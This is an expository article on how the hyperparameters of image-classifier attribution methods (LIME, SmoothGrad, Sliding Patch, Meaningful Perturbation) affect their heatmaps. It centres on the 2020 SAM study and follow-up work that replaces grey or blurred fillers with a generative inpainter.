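# Anh Nguyen's critique of attribution maps: sensitivity to hyperparameters (the SAM study, CVPR 2020)

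## Attribution maps and the settings they depend on

An attribution map is a heatmap that scores each pixel of an image by how much it counts for or against the output of an image classifier, a program that assigns probabilities to labels such as "goldfish" or "freight car". Many researchers call it a saliency map. Today's classifiers are neural networks with millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from those weights why a network made a particular decision, so people use attribution maps instead. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) describe a typical case. A widely used network reported a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" was brightest on the black sheep. The researchers suspected that the network's training data had too few black sheep.

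An attribution map is only useful if it reflects the classifier and the picture. In *SAM*, a paper for the computer vision conference CVPR, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) argued that many maps also depend heavily on the explanation method's settings, or hyperparameters, which users often pick at random or by trial and error.

Anh Nguyen, the senior member of the group, is an associate professor of computer science at Auburn University with a doctorate from the University of Wyoming, according to Auburn Engineering's page *Anh Nguyen*. Nguyen was already known for "fooling images", which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) described in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, published at CVPR in 2015. They mutated images at random and kept each mutation that raised a classifier's confidence in some label. This produced abstract patterns and static that no person would recognise but that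 networks labelled as familiar objects with up to 99.99% confidence. The result matters for attribution maps because several methods run the classifier on altered images unlike anything in its training data.

The first figure of the SAM paper uses a photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. ResNet-50, a common classifier, labels it "matchstick" with a probability of 0.535. An attribution map is meant to show whether that probability came from the flame, the stick, or something in the background that tends to appear in pictures of matches. High scores on the background, rather than the flame, would be a reason to distrust the classifier on other pictures. The figure shows twelve maps of this one prediction, from four methods at three values of one setting each, and no two are the same.

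Bansal and colleagues write the general case as

a = A(f, x, H)

Here x is a colour image of d × d pixels, f is the classifier, which returns the probability f(x) of the label in question, and A is the attribution method, whose settings are H. The result a is a d × d grid of numbers between −1 and 1. A positive aᵢ means that pixel i counts for the label, and a negative aᵢ means that it counts against it. The classifier and the image are part of the decision being studied, but H is only part of the method used to study it, so it is awkward if the result depends on H.

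### Gradient maps and SmoothGrad

The gradient map has an empty H. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The size of a weight then tells how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but in the immediate neighbourhood of one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are derivatives:

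a = ∂L(x)/∂x

L(x) is the raw score for the label, before the network turns its scores into probabilities. Each entry of the gradient is the change in that score per tiny change in one pixel. A single backward pass computes every entry, so the method is very fast.

The maps tend to be speckled, though, with high scores on pixels that look meaningless to a person. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, traced one pixel's derivatives while they altered an image by an amount too small to see. The label stayed correct throughout, but the derivatives swung widely. Derivatives also suffer from saturation, where a feature matters a great deal but its derivative is near zero because the score has levelled off. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, objected that for a truly linear classifier the derivative is identical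 for every image, so it cannot show what mattered in a particular one.

SmoothGrad, the remedy that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient maps of N noisy copies of the image:

a = (1/N) Σ ∂L(x + εₙ)/∂x

Each εₙ is random noise from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The method's two settings are the sample count N, which determines how closely the average approaches its limit, and the noise level σ, which determines how wide a neighbourhood of the image the average covers. Smilkov and colleagues judged that noise of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range worked well, though the best level varied by image, and they saw little change in the maps above N = 50. They made both judgements by eye because they had no numerical test of a good map.

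### Methods that hide part of the image

Another family of methods treats the classifier as a sealed box and asks what happens to the output when part of the picture is missing. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network switched to "tennis ball". Bansal and colleagues call this method Sliding Patch; others call it occlusion. The score of pixel i is

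aᵢ = f(x) − f(x̄ᵢ)

where x̄ᵢ is the image with the patch centred on that pixel.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) give an example in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*. The classifier gives a 224 × 224 pixel photograph of a freight car the label "freight car" with a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey patch of 29 × 29 pixels lowers the probability to 0.391, so the score at the centre of the patch is 0.832 − 0.391 = 0.441. The score is zero where the patch leaves the probability unchanged and negative where it raises the probability. The patch moves in steps of three pixels, which gives (224 − 29)/3 + 1 = 66 positions across and 66 down, so the full map takes 4,356 runs of the classifier. Interpolation then enlarges the 66 × 66 grid to the size of the photograph.

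That 0.441 depends on the patch size, the stride and the fill colour. Grey is the usual fill because it is roughly the average colour of an ImageNet picture. A stride of one pixel would give a finer map but take nearly nine times as much computation. There is no rule for the patch size. *Grad-CAM*, a 2016 paper on a different attribution method, used Sliding Patch for comparison. It includes maps for six patch sizes between 10 × 10 and 90 × 90 and, based on how the maps look, presents 35 × 35 as a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

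LIME hides irregular regions, and many at a time. The method comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It first cuts the image into S superpixels, patches of adjacent and similar pixels that it treats as single units. It then makes N altered copies, greying out a random set of superpixels in each, and runs the classifier on all of them. A copy z corresponds to a string z′ of ones and zeros, one digit per superpixel, with 1 for visible and 0 for grey. Finally LIME looks for the weights w that make the sum

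Σ π(z) (f(z) − w·z′)²

as small as possible. The factor π(z) shrinks as z gets further from the original image, so that lightly altered copies count for more. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of superpixels that may have a non-zero weight, to keep the explanation short. Every pixel takes the weight of its superpixel.

Agarwal and Nguyen report LIME's default settings as S = 50 superpixels and N = 1000 samples. Fifty superpixels allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion, and LIME tries a thousand of them. The random seed, the number that initializes the random number generator, determines which thousand. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this harmless and described the method as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights samples by distance. How to divide the image into superpixels is another choice, and researchers are still studying it. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*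 (2026) evaluates segmentation strategies for LIME on document images.

Meaningful Perturbation, or MP, is the method of Fong and Vedaldi. It does without a fixed patch and searches for the smallest region whose blurring destroys the class score. The search works on a mask m, a grid of values from 0 (leave the pixel alone) to 1 (blur it fully), and minimises

λ‖m‖₁ + f(x̄)

where x̄ is the image after blurring through the mask. (Fong and Vedaldi number their mask the other way round, with 1 for an untouched pixel; the version here follows Bansal and colleagues.) The first term adds up the mask and so penalises large regions, the second penalises any probability that survives, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. The finished mask is the attribution map.

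Without further constraints, this search can mislead the classifier without hiding the object. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's trials, the mask did this with fine swirls along the rim of a cup. They therefore ran the search on a coarse 28 × 28 mask that was enlarged at each step, penalized abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values, and shifted the image by a few random pixels so that no solution could rely on exact positions. Each change added settings. The settings that matter most for the later dispute are the blur radius (10 by default), the number of iterations (300), and the initial mask. Fong and Vedaldi started from a centred circle just large enough to suppress the score by 99%. Bansal and colleagues object that the circle favours pictures with the object in the middle, as in most ImageNet pictures. Starting from a random mask instead adds a random seed to MP's settings.

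### Scoring a map without knowing the right answer

Looking at the photograph is enough to check the label "matchstick", but not to check which pixels produced the 0.535. The map is meant to supply that information, so researchers have no known answer to compare it with and rely on indirect tests instead. Even the speckle in gradient maps may be accurate, since Smilkov and colleagues conceded that the scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision.

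Localization error is one measure used to evaluate attribution maps. A program draws a box around the high-scoring part of the map and compares it with the box that people drew around the object. The error is the share of images in which the two boxes fail to match. This measures how well maps locate objects rather than how well they identify the causes of a classification. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier labels the image "car" partly because of the road, a faithful map should highlight the road, but doing so will worsen its localization error. The measure is also lenient on ImageNet, where objects are large and central. Agarwal and Nguyen found that a box around the entire image, drawn without any map, has an error of only 38.56%.

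Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two measures that don't use human-drawn boxes. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels from the image in order of attribution, highest first, and plots the probability of the label against the fraction removed. If the map ranks the pixels well, the probability drops sharply early on, so a small area under the curve is good. For the insertion score, the program adds the highest-ranked pixels first to an empty or blurred canvas, and a large area is good.

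Like Sliding Patch and LIME, the insertion and deletion scores face the problem of how to remove a pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that a classifier can mistake an oval piece of a picture on a plain canvas for a balloon, so they started insertion from a heavily blurred copy. They used a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can infer what a small blur hides. The scores therefore depend on settings too, and a map may score well partly because it hides pixels in a similar way to the test.

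Comparing two maps with each other is easier, and it needs no right answer. The main tool in the SAM study is SSIM, the structural similarity index, which engineers devised to judge the quality of compressed images. For two small windows u and v at the same place in the two maps it is

SSIM(u, v) = (2μᵤμᵥ + c₁)(2σᵤᵥ + c₂) / ((μᵤ² + μᵥ² + c₁)(σᵤ² + σᵥ² + c₂))

where μ stands for a mean, σ² for a variance and σᵤᵥ for the covariance of the two windows; c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is 1 when the maps are identical and falls as their patterns diverge. A low value shows that a change of setting altered the map. It cannot show which version was the better one, or whether either was any good.

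### Robust classifiers, and the doubts before 2020

Since a map depends on f as well as H, Bansal and colleagues ran every test on both ordinary and robust classifiers. A robust classifier is trained partly on adversarial images. At each training step, an attack looks for the small change to the picture that most misleads the network, and the network then learns the correct label for the altered picture. For the robust version of the GoogLeNet classifier, the attack took seven steps per image and could move the picture by a total distance of at most 3, measured across all pixel values together. This training makes a network hard to mislead with small pixel changes, but it lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.86% to 50.94% for GoogLeNet and from 75.59% to 56.25% for ResNet-50.

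Before the SAM paper, several groups had reported that tiny changes to the image could alter an attribution map considerably. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights of networks and found that the maps of some methods hardly changed. In the notation above, these studies varied x and f. The people who had looked at H were mostly tuning one method, as with the noise levels of SmoothGrad and the patch sizes in *Grad-CAM*. An exception was *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), a case study with biological data that tested whether a different algorithm for cutting up the image would change LIME's explanations, but it covered only one setting of one method. Nobody had yet systematically varied the settings of several methods while keeping the image and the classifier fixed.

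## The 2020 study and its case that attribution maps are unreliable

Bansal and colleagues ran that experiment and used it to argue that attribution maps are unreliable. Suppose a doctor runs LIME on a classifier's reading of a scan, and a colleague runs it again with a different random seed. The classifier and the scan are the same, but the second map highlights different tissue. Neither seed is more correct than the other, so the doctors have no reason to prefer either map. If the maps differ on what drove the decision, at least one is wrong, and the doctors have no known answer to check them against. Because the explanation isn't reproducible and may be wrong, they have good reason to stop trusting it.

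Bansal and colleagues compare this with reinforcement learning, where sensitivity to settings has made published results hard to replicate. They ask that an explanation be "reproducible and invariant to arbitrary hyperparameter choices", as well as faithful to the classifier. This requirement is most justified for a random seed, which is arbitrary by design. A user could have a reason to prefer one patch size or noise level, but researchers have mostly chosen both by eye.

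### What happened when one setting changed

Bansal and colleagues used four classifiers: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a robust version of each, GoogLeNet-R and ResNet-R. They randomly chose 1,735 test images from those in ImageNet's 50,000-image validation set that all four classifiers label correctly. This leaves out the classifiers' mistakes, which are often what people most want explained. For each image, they made a reference map, usually at the method's default settings, then changed one setting and measured how similar the new maps were to the reference. Besides SSIM, they used Spearman correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels, and a measure that compares the maps' edge patterns.

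The table gives the average SSIM, where 1 would mean that the change of setting had no effect.

| Setting varied | GoogLeNet | GoogLeNet-R | ResNet-50 | ResNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, random seed (0 against 1 to 4) | 0.586 | 0.713 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| MP, random seed (0 against 1 to 4) | 0.741 | 0.957 | 0.722 | 0.948 |
| SmoothGrad, sample count (50 against 100 to 800) | 0.642 | 0.965 | 0.785 | 0.978 |
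| Sliding Patch, patch side (29 pixels against 5 to 53) | 0.621 | 0.654 | 0.824 | 0.687 |
| Sliding Patch, patch side (53 pixels against 52 and 54) | 0.922 | 0.989 | 0.963 | 0.989 |

LIME did worst. Averaged over the four classifiers, its maps were less alike after a change of seed (0.63) than Sliding Patch maps were after a large change of patch size (0.70). LIME divides the picture into the same superpixels whatever the seed, so its maps keep their outlines and score well on the edge measure, but the weights inside the outlines change. On one picture, the SSIM was 0.18 for ResNet-50 and 0.78 for ResNet-R, but this is an extreme case that Bansal and colleagues chose because it had the widest gap between the two networks. They chose several other illustrations the same way, including one where increasing the number of samples from 500 to 1,000 gave ResNet-50 an SSIM of 0.09.

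Two further tests of MP started from the standard circular mask instead of a random one. One varied the blur radius (5 and 30 pixels, against the default 10), and the other varied the number of iterations (10, 150 and 450, against the default 300). As the radius grew, ResNet-50's maps broke up into scattered specks while ResNet-R's merged into smooth regions, so someone comparing the two networks could reach different conclusions at different radii. In the most extreme pictures, the SSIM was 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.85 for ResNet-R in the blur test, and 0.35 and 0.93 in the iteration test.

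In the iteration test, Bansal and colleagues followed the mask for a picture of a studio couch step by step. For ResNet-50 the search never settled, and the mask was noisy at iterations 289, 309 and 319, stable at 379 and 409, and noisy again at 449. The default stopping point of 300 falls within this range, so the published map of the couch would depend on exactly when the program stopped. For ResNet-R the search reached its final mask after about ten iterations.

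SmoothGrad's sample count is a less clear case. Smilkov and colleagues had seen little change above 50 samples. Bansal and colleagues agree that the maps can look stable, but object that individual pixels still change, which matters to anyone who needs pixel-level precision. Some of that change is error left over from stopping at 50 samples. The noise level also mattered. When Bansal and colleagues moved it from 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.3, the average Spearman correlation for GoogLeNet-R was 2.5 times that for GoogLeNet.

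The patch-size results are easier to explain. Bansal and colleagues used two 224 × 224 pixel images of a tennis ball on a blank background, with the ball 19 pixels across in one and 84 in the other. With the large ball, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps because they hid too little of the ball to affect the probability much. With the small ball, the highlighted square grew with the patch. A 53-pixel patch covers the whole 19-pixel ball from 53 − 19 + 1 = 35 positions in each direction, and every one of those positions gets the full score, so the map shows a square at least 35 pixels wide. Users of real photographs don't know in advance how large the relevant object is. But the sensitivity follows directly from the definition of the method, and the conference poster by Bansal and colleagues describes Sliding Patch maps as sensitive to patch size "by design".

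### Steadier maps for robust classifiers, with one exception

In nine of the ten comparisons in the table, the robust network has the steadier maps. The exception is ResNet-R under large changes of patch size, at 0.687 against 0.824 for ResNet-50. However, Bansal and colleagues report that robust training brought no significant gain for Sliding Patch, and none for LIME that held across all three similarity measures. They explain that the training protected the networks against small changes to many pixels, but not against a grey square covering part of the picture.

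That would explain why there was no gain, but not why there was a loss. Some of ResNet-50's apparent stability may come from blank maps. For pictures with very large objects, such as a white fence, Bansal and colleagues found that even a 53-pixel patch barely lowered the probability. The scores were then near zero at every patch size, and two near-zero maps get a high SSIM whether or not they are informative.

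Later work also suggests caution about calling a classifier stable without specifying the attribution method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared three networks that were all highly accurate on chest X-rays. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the most stable maps, with an overlap score of 0.777. With Grad-CAM++, its score fell by 17.3% and DenseNet201 scored highest. Similarly, robust training made SmoothGrad and MP maps more stable, but it may not do the same for untested methods.

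### Why dataset averages hide the problem

Two maps can differ pixel by pixel and still be equally good, so Bansal and colleagues also measured how much each image's accuracy scores varied across settings. The clearest result came from the smallest change, a patch of 52 or 54 pixels instead of 53. The maps were almost identical, yet the localization error for a single image had an average standard deviation of 0.093 on GoogLeNet and 0.118 on ResNet-50. The mean errors were 0.352 and 0.465, so the deviation was about 10 percentage points, or roughly a quarter of the mean. The paper's text gives this as about 10% of the mean, which understates the effect.

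The effect can be this large because localization scores each picture as either a match or a miss, and a slight change in the map can move a box past the cut-off. If one of three patch sizes gives a different result from the other two, the picture's standard deviation is 0.47 or 0.58, depending on the formula. An average standard deviation of 0.118 therefore means that between a fifth and a quarter of the pictures changed. Insertion and deletion scores change gradually and varied less. For LIME on ResNet-50, the insertion score averaged 0.722, with a deviation of 0.042 across seeds.

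Published comparisons usually report one average over a whole dataset, and there the variation nearly disappears. LIME on ResNet-50 has a mean localization error of 0.295, and the result for a single picture has an average standard deviation of 0.157 across seeds. A new seed turns some matches into misses and some misses into matches, and over 1,735 pictures these changes mostly cancel. If the pictures vary independently and by similar amounts, the standard deviation of the overall mean is

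0.157 / √1735 ≈ 0.157 / 41.7 ≈ 0.004

The seed matters about forty times as much to a doctor with one scan as to a researcher repeating the benchmark. The researcher would typically get errors between 29.1% and 29.9% across several seeds, and might conclude that the seed hardly matters.

The largest ratio in the study also depends on how many pictures were averaged. To find out which settings matter most, Bansal and colleagues computed the mean insertion score over all 1,735 pictures at each value of a setting, then took the standard deviation of those means. For LIME, it was 130.5 times as large when they varied the number of superpixels as when they varied the seed. Changing the number of superpixels tends to shift the scores of many pictures in the same direction, so the shift remains after averaging, while the seed's effect is divided by about 41.7, the square root of 1,735. The shift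 from changing the number of superpixels is therefore about three times as large (130.5 / 41.7) as the seed's effect on a single picture. With 100 pictures, the same experiment would have given a ratio of about 31.

The number of superpixels probably matters more than the seed, but nowhere near 130 times more to a person reading one map. The same correction lowers MP's ratios, each compared with the seed, from 74 to about 1.8 for the number of iterations and from 16.6 to about 0.4 for the blur radius. The iteration test also included runs of only ten steps, when the search on an ordinary network has barely begun, so some of the measured effect comes from the range of iterations chosen.

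### The argument that smoothing can mislead

Bansal and colleagues also object to methods that clean up gradient maps, and their argument starts from the maps of robust classifiers. For a photograph of a goblet, the gradient maps of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were speckled, as usual, while those of the robust versions followed the goblet's outline. The robust maps also changed less when the researchers added random noise to the picture. The SSIM between the maps before and after was 0.22 for GoogLeNet and 0.74 for GoogLeNet-R. Over all the pictures, the Spearman correlation was about 36 times as high for the robust networks as for the ordinary ones. A correlation can't exceed 1, so for the ordinary networks it must have been below 0.03, which means the noise left almost nothing of the original ranking of pixels.

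The paper wrongly describes the clear outlines as observed "for the first time". Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had already published gradient maps of robust and ordinary networks side by side in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), using handwritten digits, small colour photographs and a version of ImageNet with a handful of broad classes. The robust networks' gradients followed visible edges, while the ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise. The maps were only scaled and clipped. Tsipras and colleagues credit Ross and Doshi-Velez with an earlier, similar finding for networks trained with a penalty on their gradients. Bansal and colleagues don't cite the 2018 paper, although they took ResNet-R from a group that included Tsipras. Their contribution was to measure how well the maps withstand noise and changes in settings, over 1,735 pictures.

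Bansal and colleagues tested smoothing by comparing ResNet-50's SmoothGrad maps with the plain gradient map of ResNet-R. In one example, the SSIM between the two networks' plain gradient maps was 0.518. It rose to 0.667 when SmoothGrad averaged ResNet-50's gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image, and to 0.738 with 800 copies. Over the whole set, the similarity rose by a factor of up to about 1.4. Guided Backpropagation, which lets only positive signals through as it computes the gradient, raised the average SSIM from 0.239 to 0.377. They saw the same tendency with Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph.

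In a talk on the paper, they used the matchstick picture to show how this could mislead someone. GoogLeNet's plain gradient map gives some of its highest scores to background pixels, while GoogLeNet-R's gives them to the flame. After smoothing, GoogLeNet's map resembles GoogLeNet-R's. A user who saw only the smoothed map would think GoogLeNet relies on the flame, and might believe it is as robust as GoogLeNet-R.

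This is weaker evidence than the seed experiments. An SSIM of 0.377 is still low, so the two networks' maps remain quite different on average. The argument also assumes that the speckled map is the true one. If both networks do rely on the flame, smoothing has removed noise and their maps should look alike. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) warned that how much sense a gradient map makes to people may be very different from how accurately it describes the network. This also applies to the clear maps of robust networks. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found that clarity peaks at an intermediate level of robustness and declines in excessively robust networks.

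There is also a mathematical reason to expect the resemblance. The average of many gradients is the gradient of the average, so a SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient map of a different function, the class score averaged over noisy copies of the picture. Averaging over noisy copies, known as randomized smoothing, is also a way to make a classifier robust. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* that classifiers made this way have clear gradients too.

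### Sensitivity as a score

Bansal and colleagues end by proposing that researchers score attribution methods on their sensitivity to settings, alongside the usual measures of accuracy. Users of a method that scores poorly would know to check several seeds or sample counts before relying on a map. The score couldn't be the only criterion, because the plain gradient map has no settings and would score perfectly despite its speckle and saturation. Bansal and colleagues therefore call for a careful comparison of methods with and without settings.

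Other researchers have taken up the idea. *Interpretable Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, calls insensitivity to hyperparameters an important measure of trustworthiness. In *Unifying VXAI* (2025), Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues sorted the evaluation measures from 362 publications into 41 groups. The online catalogue from DFKI, their German research centre, has an entry for sensitivity to hyperparameters, which cites the SAM paper for the argument that high sensitivity makes a method harder to tune and reduces users' trust. The entry also lists five other works, two of them from 2019, so the measure was not entirely new in 2020. One of the five, by Graziani and colleagues (2021), describes how to choose a setting by changing it step by step until the explanations stop changing, then picking a value from that stable range.

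Data attribution methods, which score training examples instead of pixels by their influence on a model's output, have a similar problem. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, tested several on image and text models and found most were sensitive to certain settings. For one version of influence functions, which estimate a training example's effect from the model's derivatives, raising a stabilizing constant from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the accuracy score. The best values also differed between datasets and models. Using the model as it was after five rounds of training worked best for a small network on handwritten digits but poorly for a larger one on colour photographs.

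Unlike researchers who study heatmaps, Wang and colleagues could check whether their attribution scores were right. They retrained each model 50 times on random parts of the training data and tested whether the scores predicted the changes in its output. This showed them which setting was better, whereas SSIM only shows that two settings differ. The check takes too much computation for everyday tuning, so they derived a substitute for choosing the stabilizing constant, a quantity between 0 and 1 that needs only the original trained model. Choosing the constant that brings this quantity closest to 0.5 gave good scores in all their experiments, and often scores close to the best possible.

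## Removing image features with a generative model

Sliding Patch, LIME and MP all remove part of a picture by greying it out or blurring it, then run the classifier on the result. Agarwal and Nguyen suspected that this was part of the reason their maps change so much with the settings. They posted the argument in October 2019 and revised it in 2020. The altered pictures are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the classifier's training images. Ordinary training photographs don't include dogs with grey blocks over half their bodies, and the fooling images had already shown how badly networks can handle unfamiliar input.

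In an image of a freight car, a grey patch over part of the car roughly halved the probability of "freight car". One of LIME's samples left the car in view but greyed out much of the background, and the probability fell to 0.003. Agarwal and Nguyen thought it more likely that the classifier was reacting to the strange grey shapes than that the background mattered more than the car. They proposed replacing the grey with plausible content from an inpainter, a generative model that completes masked pictures.

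### Swapping the filler

All three methods build their altered pictures with the same formula:

x̄ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + f ⊙ m

Here x is the photograph, m is a mask with 1 for hidden pixels and 0 for the rest, f is a filler image, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The result is the photograph outside the mask and the filler inside it. Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the usual grey or blurred filler with f = G(m, x), the output of an inpainter G given the mask and the photograph. They used two versions of DeepFill-v1, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places365, a collection of scenes, to match their two classifiers. They left the rest of Sliding Patch and LIME unchanged and called the new versions SP-G and LIME-G.

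In early trials, adding an inpainter to MP did not make its maps more accurate. Agarwal and Nguyen attributed this to MP's unstable search and its penalties for large or uneven masks, so they wrote a simpler search, MP2. It starts from an empty mask, switches on the two mask cells with the largest gradients at each step, and stops when the label's probability reaches chance level, which is 0.001 for ImageNet's 1,000 labels. This removes four of MP's settings, including the fixed 300 iterations. MP2 still removes image features by blurring them, while MP2-G uses an inpainter.

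### Deleting the object or preserving it

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) had already built an explanation method, FIDO-CA, around the same inpainter in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*. It can look for the smallest region whose replacement sharply lowers the class score (the deletion objective) or the smallest region that keeps the score high when the inpainter replaces everything else (the preservation objective).

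Chang and colleagues chose preservation because deletion left more stray marks on the maps. They suspected that deletion is too easy, since any change that favours one of the other 999 labels will lower the score, including adversarial changes too small for people to see. Keeping one particular label's score high by accident is much harder.

Agarwal and Nguyen chose deletion because it suits their inpainter, DeepFill, which learned to fill holes from their surroundings. When they masked the bird in a photograph, DeepFill produced a believable scene without the bird, but when they kept only the bird, it filled the background with feathers and beaks.

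MP2-G scored better than FIDO-CA on every accuracy measure, and Agarwal and Nguyen took this to confirm that deletion suits inpainters better. But the two methods also search for their masks in different ways, and MP2, which has no inpainter, beat FIDO-CA too, with a localization error of 24.4% against 27.9%. The simpler search may explain much of the difference. The scores also depend on how the boxes are drawn. In the evaluation by Chang and colleagues, FIDO-CA had an error of 57.0%, about twice as high.

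### Checking the results

To measure how well each filler removes an object, Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the birds in 1,000 photographs and tested the results on another classifier, Inception-v3, which had recognised 92.3% of the originals. It still correctly labelled 26.4% of the pictures when the bird was replaced with blur, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with an inpainted background and 4.4% with random noise. In the paper's summary, they describe blurred and greyed-out birds as three times more recognisable than inpainted ones, but this is true only of blur. Noise removed the birds best, so the argument for inpainting has to include its realism as well as how well it removes objects.

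Across 2,000 ImageNet photographs, blurring the entire picture at MP's default radius still left the correct label with an average probability of 0.32. This is a serious problem for MP because it means that for some pictures, no mask of any size can bring the probability down to chance.

Inpainting improved accuracy only slightly. It lowered LIME's localization error from 28.05% to 26.55%, and Sliding Patch's from 41.9% to 38.95%, which is about the error from drawing a box around the whole picture. MP2-G had the lowest error, 24.03%, compared with 29.35% for the original MP. However, MP2 with ordinary blur had an error of 24.4%, so inpainting accounted for only 0.37 points of the improvement. That is a net gain of about seven pictures in 2,000, which could easily be chance.

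Inpainting had a clearer effect on the deletion score, where lower is better, improving all three methods on both datasets. The paper's text calls MP2-G the best method, but LIME-G has the lowest reported scores, with 0.117 against MP2-G's 0.131 on ImageNet and 0.158 against 0.187 on Places365.

The stability test followed the SAM study. For each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, Agarwal and Nguyen made several maps at different settings and averaged the similarity of every pair.

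| Setting varied | SSIM, usual filler | SSIM, inpainter | Rank correlation, usual filler | Rank correlation, inpainter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding Patch, five patch sizes | 0.698 | 0.781 | 0.404 | 0.317 |
| LIME, five seeds, 50 superpixels | 0.553 | 0.647 | 0.573 | 0.667 |
| LIME, five seeds, 150 superpixels | 0.163 | 0.371 | 0.155 | 0.379 |
| MP2, three mask sizes | 0.476 | 0.479 | 0.522 | 0.698 |

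LIME improved on both measures, with the largest gains at 150 superpixels, but an SSIM of 0.371 means that two random seeds still give quite different maps. MP2 improved in rank correlation but barely in SSIM.

Sliding Patch got worse in rank correlation. Agarwal and Nguyen call the two versions "on par" because the standard deviations are high, at 0.261 and 0.206. But those measure the spread across individual images. The average over 1,000 images is uncertain by about 0.01, so the gap of 0.087 is real. Sliding Patch also got worse on Places365.

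A likely reason is that larger parts of SP-G's maps are near zero, where the ranking of pixels is close to arbitrary. When a patch of 53 × 53 pixels lay outside the box around the object, replacing it with grey still changed the probability by 0.09 on average, while inpainting it changed the probability by 0.04. Inpainting therefore keeps the highlighted area closer to the object but leaves more of the map near zero.

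### Why LIME's grey samples give unstable maps

Agarwal and Nguyen also checked how the classifier labeled LIME's samples. They ran LIME on 200 pictures with 500 samples each. Of these 100,000 partly greyed-out images, the classifier gave about 20.5% one of three labels: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", a frilly mushroom. If the images were spread evenly over ImageNet's labels, those three would account for 0.3%. The labels of the inpainted samples were spread almost evenly.

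This explains how a change of seed can alter the map. LIME learns its weights from differences in probability between samples. If nearly every sample looks like a jigsaw puzzle, the probability of the true label is near zero whichever superpixels are hidden, and the fitted model has little to learn from except noise. For one photograph of a kuvasz, a white dog, the classifier labelled four of five grey samples "paper towel". When an inpainter filled the same masked regions, the probability of "kuvasz" often stayed high and fell when the mask covered the dog's eye. LIME-G then highlighted the eye with every seed.

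The inpainter can cause the opposite failure. The images on which LIME was steadier than LIME-G were mostly of birds and medium-sized objects. In examples of this kind, the original label kept a high probability whichever superpixels were inpainted, so the samples again hardly differed. Agarwal and Nguyen suggested that an inpainter might do better if it took the class into account.

### Features that their surroundings give away

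An inpainter fills a hole with whatever the rest of the image makes likely. If it recreates the removed feature, the classifier's probability doesn't change, and the feature receives no attribution even if the classifier depends on it.

Nguyen's own group found this problem in text. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, tested Input Marginalization, a method that Siwon Kim and colleagues had published the year before. It replaces a word with suggestions from BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, and averages the classifier's output over them, weighted by BERT's probabilities. If BERT gives the original word a probability of p, that share of the average is simply the original output f(x), so

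drop in class probability ≤ (1 − p) f(x) ≤ 1 − p

In a sentence about people preparing hot air balloons, BERT predicted "hot" with a probability of 0.9997. Its score is therefore close to zero for any classifier. Pham and colleagues confirmed this by randomizing the classifier's last layer three times; the scores of "hot" and "air" stayed near zero each time. The problem is common, too. BERT's first guess was the original word in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the dataset, and its average probability for those words was at least 0.81, which leaves a typical ceiling of 0.19. (The method reports its scores as log-odds, which stretches this scale, but a word as predictable as "hot" still gets almost nothing.)

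Pham and colleagues found no evidence that the method beats plain deletion of the word. They deleted the words each method ranked highest, retrained the classifier and measured the loss of accuracy. Plain deletion did significantly better in one of six comparisons, and the other five showed no significant difference. Its rankings also agreed better overall with the words people had marked as important.

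One reason is that deleting a single word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 points, so there was little unnaturalness to repair. LIME deletes about half the words, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. BERT did help LIME, whose maps then did slightly better in the retraining test but agreed no better with human judgement. The image results are similar. A 29-pixel patch covers under 2% of a photograph, whereas LIME hides about half of it, and LIME's stability improved more clearly than Sliding Patch's.

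The text study also confirmed that methods get better deletion scores when they remove features the way the test does. Plain deletion came first and Input Marginalization last when the test deleted words, but Input Marginalization came first when the test replaced words using BERT. This bias makes Agarwal and Nguyen's deletion scores more convincing, because their test blanked out pixels much as Sliding Patch and LIME do, and the inpainted versions still scored better.

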